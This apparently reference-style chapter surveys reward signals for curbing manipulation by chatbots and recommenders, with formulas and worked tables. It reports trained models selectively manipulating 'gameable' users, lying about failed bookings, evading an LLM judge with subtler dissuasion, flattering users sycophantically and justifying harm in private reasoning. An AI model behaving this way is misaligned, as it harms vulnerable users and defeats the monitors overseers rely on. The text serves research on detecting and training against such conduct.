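The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

Most real users would not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging a drug habit, so in the conversations about personal problems the researchers also tried making only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by background details, such as hints that a user was gullible, so it could please gameable users without losing good ratings from the rest. The result did not depend on those particular hints.

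Manipulation is hard to find when it targets only a small share of users. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. If a model manipulated every gameable user and nobody else, a check of random users would find manipulation in only 2 percent of conversations, and an imperfect judge could easily flag that many by mistake.

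All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that the rewards in the smoking conversations were unrealistic. But a company can have this problem even if few of its users are like the simulated ones.

OpenAI soon had a milder version of this problem. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

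OpenAI's tests before the release did not track sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the update, but these tests were a poor check because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

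Meta reached a similar conclusion about thumbs-up ratings when it trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The team built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on talking, but found them unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favoured flattery.

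Meta instead relied mainly on trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. But a rater choosing the more engaging reply may still pick one that keeps a tired person talking. The main quality measures that Nie and colleagues describe include emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

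### The disclosure gap

To train against hidden influence, a company needs to measure how much of an output's effect depends on people not understanding it. In their 2023 comparison of definitions, Carroll and colleagues consider asking people whether they were aware of an influence. But people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

An alternative is to explain the influence to some people and see whether they act differently. The disclosure gap, a measure defined for this reference, is how much less often people take the wanted step once they know how and why the system chose an output:

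disclosure gap = rate without the explanation − rate with the explanation

In the invented case of the sales page, 4.2 percent of visitors subscribe when they see the countdown. Suppose only 3.1 percent subscribe when the page also tells them that the timer restarts for everyone. The disclosure gap is 1.1 percentage points, so about a quarter of the subscriptions depended on visitors not knowing about the restart. On the plain page, 3 percent subscribe, so the disclosure removes nearly all of the countdown's advantage.

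The company could then train its software on

score = subscription rate − k × disclosure gap

where k is the size of the penalty. If k is 1, the score is simply the rate at which informed visitors subscribe. The countdown still wins, by 3.1 to 3, if we assume that the plain page has no gap. It loses once k is above about 1.1. A company that thinks misleading people is worse than merely failing to sell to them has a reason to choose a higher k.

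With 100,000 visitors for each version, a difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Part of the gap may also reflect general wariness, as with DISARM's warnings. If an equally prominent notice on the plain page lowered its sales from 3 to 2.8 percent, wariness might account for 0.2 points of the countdown's gap and the false deadline for the remaining 0.9.

The largest problem is that the disclosure gap can miss open influence. Suppose 60 percent of users stay when the companion chatbot pleads with them, and 60 percent still stay after reading that it pleads because this keeps people talking. The disclosure gap is zero, the same as for a prescription reminder that users follow just as often once they know how the app chose its wording. An optimizer that had to reduce its disclosure gap might therefore replace hidden tactics with open pressure. The night-time illness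 posts could also have a small gap.

The exercise default would get a more sensible result. If new users keep to three sessions a week after learning that the app chose that number because it made people exercise more, the gap is zero and the company has no reason to drop the default. If many of them switch to two, the default worked partly because they hadn't noticed it.

A system could also reduce the gap by making explanations ineffective. If it writes the explanation itself, it may settle on one that nobody reads. Someone else should write it, and the company should check that people have understood it. This is practical for a sales page that thousands of people see, but less so for a chatbot, which writes a new reply each time. Its developer would have to test whole strategies, such as pleading, or train a model to predict the gap for each reply, and the chatbot could learn to exploit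 that model's mistakes.

### Written principles

Developers also train models on written principles, some of which resemble the disclosure gap. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to avoid deceptive actions and to treat influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The second principle applies the same idea without an experiment, because the model has to consider what would happen if the person knew about the influence.

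OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company still described as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the Spec's section "Seek the truth together", OpenAI says it wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. This covers open influence as well as hidden influence. For example, a chatbot that openly pleads with a user to stay because its developer wants longer conversations is steering that user with an agenda.

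A text like this does not change a model's behaviour until someone trains the model on it. One method is to have a language model judge replies against the principles, then train on its judgements. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but accepts that Claude's outputs may not always match it. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o was updated, but a new reward pushed the model towards it, and no pre-release test checked whether the model still followed the principle.

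A principle that relies on the model's own judgement has another weakness, because the training that teaches a tactic may also teach the model to defend it. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Its reasoning hardly ever led it to avoid the harmful behaviour. The model would probably have passed a test based only on whether it was comfortable with what it was doing. Researchers disagree about how far such reasoning reflects what produces a model's replies, so this is better evidence about the value of the model's self-assessment than about its motives.

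### Penalties from a judge of tactics

The reason test leads naturally to a penalty for tactics that misdirect people's thinking. An LLM judge reads each reply and estimates how likely it is to contain, say, a false deadline or misplaced guilt. The training score becomes

score = user's rating − p × judge's estimate

where p sets the size of the penalty. A stricter version discards any reply the judge objects to, however much the user liked it.

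Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge:

- The judge discarded conversations in which it thought the chatbot had behaved harmfully.
- It did the same, but with a list of principles to apply.
- It scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- It picked out harmful conversations, and the researchers used them as examples of what not to do.

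The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best, and combining their strengths did not help much. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a judge to recognize because a considerate travel agent might ask the same question.

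A model doesn't have to plan to deceive the judge for this to happen. If a chatbot produces 1,000 manipulative replies that users like and the judge catches 900, the remaining 100 are ones that don't look manipulative to this judge. Training makes replies like them more frequent, so the judge will probably catch a smaller proportion in the next round. In two of the four kinds of conversation, those about personal problems and politics, the judge removed much of the problematic material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline examples that remained.

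Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary safety training data. Even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

Removing the reward for a tactic may not stop a chatbot from using it. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and training had strengthened the habit. A companion chatbot could pick up guilt trips the same way, from old conversations full of them. Its developer would have to clean up the training conversations as well as the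 reward.

Developers can look for signs that a model is exploiting its judge. For example, a reward model trained on conversations with the public preferred the replies of the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. The time or effort that active users put into the chatbot, which Meta calls engagement depth, fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models, or a rate above 65 percent, as a warning. A developer could also keep one judge of manipulation out of training and use it only to check the results.

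The penalty also depends on what information the judge has. Relevant facts, such as how the timer works, would help it distinguish a false deadline from a real one. But even with those facts, a judge's verdicts on borderline cases may differ from people's, as they often did for Google DeepMind's judge. Someone then has to decide which verdict is right, and that requires a view about how much guilt or fear a situation warrants.

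### Subtracting regretted sales

A harm signal can ignore tactics and count bad outcomes. The company with the sales page could subtract a weight w for each subscription that the customer later regrets:

score = subscriptions − w × regretted subscriptions

| | Plain page | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Regretted subscriptions | 300 | 1,470 |
| Score with w = 0 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
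| Score with w = 1 | 2,700 | 2,730 |
| Score with w = 2 | 2,400 | 1,260 |

With w = 1, a regretted subscription counts as zero, and the countdown still scores higher because it also produces 30 more satisfied subscribers. With w = 2, each regretted subscription cancels out a satisfied one, and the countdown scores much lower. The ranking switches when w is just above 1.

The right weight depends on how much people lose compared with what others gain. If the company wants the score to match the total effect on customers, w should be

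w = 1 + loss to each regretful subscriber ÷ gain to each content subscriber

If a regretful subscriber loses $20 and a content one gains $50, w is 1.4 and the plain page wins. If the content subscriber gains $1,000 instead, w is only 1.02 and the countdown wins. A company that wants to give harm extra weight can choose a higher number, but no test on visitors can determine how much higher it should be.

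The company also has to find out who regrets subscribing, which could take weeks or months. If it surveys customers and only half of the regretful ones reply, it will count 150 regrets for the plain page and 735 for the countdown. With w = 2, the scores are then 2,700 and 2,730, so the countdown wins again. Counting refunds or cancellations instead would be worse, because the software could improve its score by making them difficult. A chatbot could do the equivalent by persuading people that they have nothing to regret.

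### Feedback given in hindsight

People who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation often don't yet know whether its advice was any good. They rate what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators the likely outcome before asking for their rating. RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", and it works as follows:

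1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by reporting whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. An evaluator rates the conversation in the light of that outcome.
4. Training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely.

The argument for this compares two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified notation, with s for the relevant facts about the world, z for the user's state of mind afterwards, and U(s, z) for how well things can be expected to go for the user given both:

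foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as the user believes them to be

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as a separate model predicts them

The user's state of mind affects both the foresight value and the hindsight value, because it affects what he decides to do. But it also affects how good the decision appears to be only in the foresight value. Suppose a chatbot falsely says a television meets a buyer's needs, and he becomes 90 percent sure that it does. If a suitable television is worth 1 to him and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model that has the specifications gives a hindsight value of −1, so the lie raises the foresight value but lowers the hindsight value.

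The separate model can make mistakes, but as long as it predicts the facts without seeing what the chatbot told the user, the chatbot cannot use those statements to mislead the model and raise its own score.

Liang and colleagues trained small models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions, while training on hindsight ratings improved both. The researchers then had 200 people ask about products in an imaginary shop and receive prepared replies from one of two trained models. Each person needed a product that met a particular requirement, and learned after buying whether it did.

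| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before knowing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after knowing it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both models before they knew the outcome. A company that looked only at end-of-conversation ratings would have had no reason to prefer the model that served customers better. Training on hindsight feedback in the shop also made the model more truthful on general tests, while training on immediate feedback made it slightly worse on several of them.

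The method works well for the false countdown, because visitors who learn that the offer never ended can judge the page properly. It works less well for harms that are slow or hard to predict, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more than a simple simulation. Like any test based on later endorsement, it also fails if the system has changed how people judge it.

### Penalties for changing what people want

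If a system can change the preferences people use to judge it, another approach is to penalize the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this by comparing users with how they might have changed anyway. They call this a natural preference shift, and approximate it by predicting how a user's preferences would develop if he saw randomly chosen items. The system's score is

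score = value now + ν₁ × original value + ν₂ × natural value

All three terms measure the value of the items the user chose. "Value now" uses his current preferences, "original value" uses the ones he started with, and "natural value" uses the ones he would have developed if shown random items. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two count. A system that turns someone into an enthusiast for one kind of video scores well on the first term, but badly on the other two if he would not otherwise have wanted those videos.

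Carroll and colleagues compared two recommenders that planned ahead for simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight in the penalized one.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without penalties did best when judged by the preferences it had helped create, but its choices were worth nothing to users when judged by their original preferences. The penalties removed most of this effect but also reduced engagement somewhat.

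Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from people's past choices. A recommender trained with the inferred preferences did nearly as well. But the method had to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that a planning recommender would gain by changing its users. The experiment shows that the penalty can work in simulation, but it doesn't show that real feeds have the problem or that the penalty would solve it.

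The penalty can also discourage welcome changes. Suppose a user discovers a love of astronomy through his feed, which random posts would never have given him. The system loses points even though he may be delighted, so it has an incentive to keep him from developing new interests. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes penalize harmless systems, but defend it as a cautious choice when nobody can list all the good changes in advance.

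### Ignoring chosen effects

A system can also be trained to disregard its effects on part of a person's state, so that it has no incentive to change or preserve that part. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a part, for example a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

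Let a be the system's action, Z(a) the delicate state that would result from it, and U the ordinary score. The two objectives are

ordinary: choose a to maximize U(a, Z(a))

path-specific: choose a to maximize U(a, Z(default))

The second calculates the score as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have after some default action. In an incentive diagram, this cuts the path through that state.

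In the example of the feed that gains by making a user worried, worry is the delicate state and mixed posts are the default. Illness posts keep the user on the feed for 35 minutes tonight. Tomorrow, they keep him on it for 60 minutes if he is worried but only 40 if he isn't.

| | Minutes tonight | Total, ordinary score | Total, path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed posts | 40 | 80 | 80 |
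| Illness posts | 35 | 95 | 75 |

The feed shows posts about illness under the ordinary score but mixed posts under the path-specific score, because making him worried no longer raises the score. The feed can still respond to worry that has another cause. If he is already anxious about a real diagnosis, the calculation takes that anxiety as given, and the feed may show him useful articles about the diagnosis.

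Under this method, a system can still do harm without gaining from it. Suppose illness posts are gripping enough to earn 45 minutes tonight instead of 35. Their path-specific total is then 85, so the feed shows them and the user becomes worried anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at it. In their simulation of a news recommender, the method slowed the change in users' tastes without making recommendations much less accurate. Tastes still changed, and did so somewhat even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

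The score is also hard to calculate. Nobody can observe how long the user would watch tomorrow if he saw the illness posts tonight but was no more worried than he would be after mixed posts. An A/B test compares people who saw different posts, but those people also differ in how worried they are. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot answer such questions except for effects over a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

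In later work, Williams and colleagues thought it was unclear whether either of these methods could prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions. Their team included the lead author of the work on natural shifts.

A cruder way to limit the incentive is to score a system only on its next output. Meta trained its chatbot characters one reply at a time, mainly because this was simpler than simulating whole conversations. But Meta also tested new versions by measuring engagement over a week. If a company keeps whichever version does best over a week, it can select for longer-term effects on users even if it trains each version one reply at a time.

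### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Cost | Delay | How a system could game it | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure gap | Moderate for a page, high for a chatbot | Short | Use open pressure, or explanations nobody reads | What to disclose, and the size of k |
| Judge of tactics | Low | None | Use tactics the judge doesn't recognize | Which feelings and arguments are appropriate |
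| Regretted sales | Moderate | Weeks or months | Discourage complaints, or change what people regret | The size of w, and when to ask |
| Simulated hindsight | Moderate | None, if the simulation is good | Exploit outcomes the simulation leaves out | Which outcomes to show |
| Penalty for unnatural shifts | High, since it needs a model of users | None after building the model | Exploit errors in the model, or hold users back | What counts as natural |
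| Path-specific objective | High, for the same reason | None after building the model | No gain from the chosen state, but side effects remain | Which states are delicate, and the default |

The judge takes little compute and gives immediate results, so a developer can apply it to every reply, but it is easy to evade. Regret takes longer to measure but is closer to what matters, so the company could use it to check the judge. For example, if two sales pages both pass the judge and customers regret one of them far more often, the judge has probably missed something. Simulated hindsight falls between the two, and a company can test it by comparing the simulated outcomes with real ones for a sample of customers.

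Another drawback of all these signals is that enough extra sales can make up for the penalty, however large its weight. With w = 2, a third sales page with 6,000 subscriptions and 1,700 regrets would score 2,600 and beat the plain page's 2,400, although it leads to more regrets than the countdown. A company could instead set a limit, such as rejecting any page where more than 15 percent of subscribers regret subscribing. The plain page would pass with 10 percent, while the countdown and the third page would fail with 35 and 28 percent. The limit should apply to vulnerable groups separately. Otherwise, if a group making up 2 percent of subscribers always regretted subscribing and nobody else did, the page would pass with an overall rate of 2 percent.
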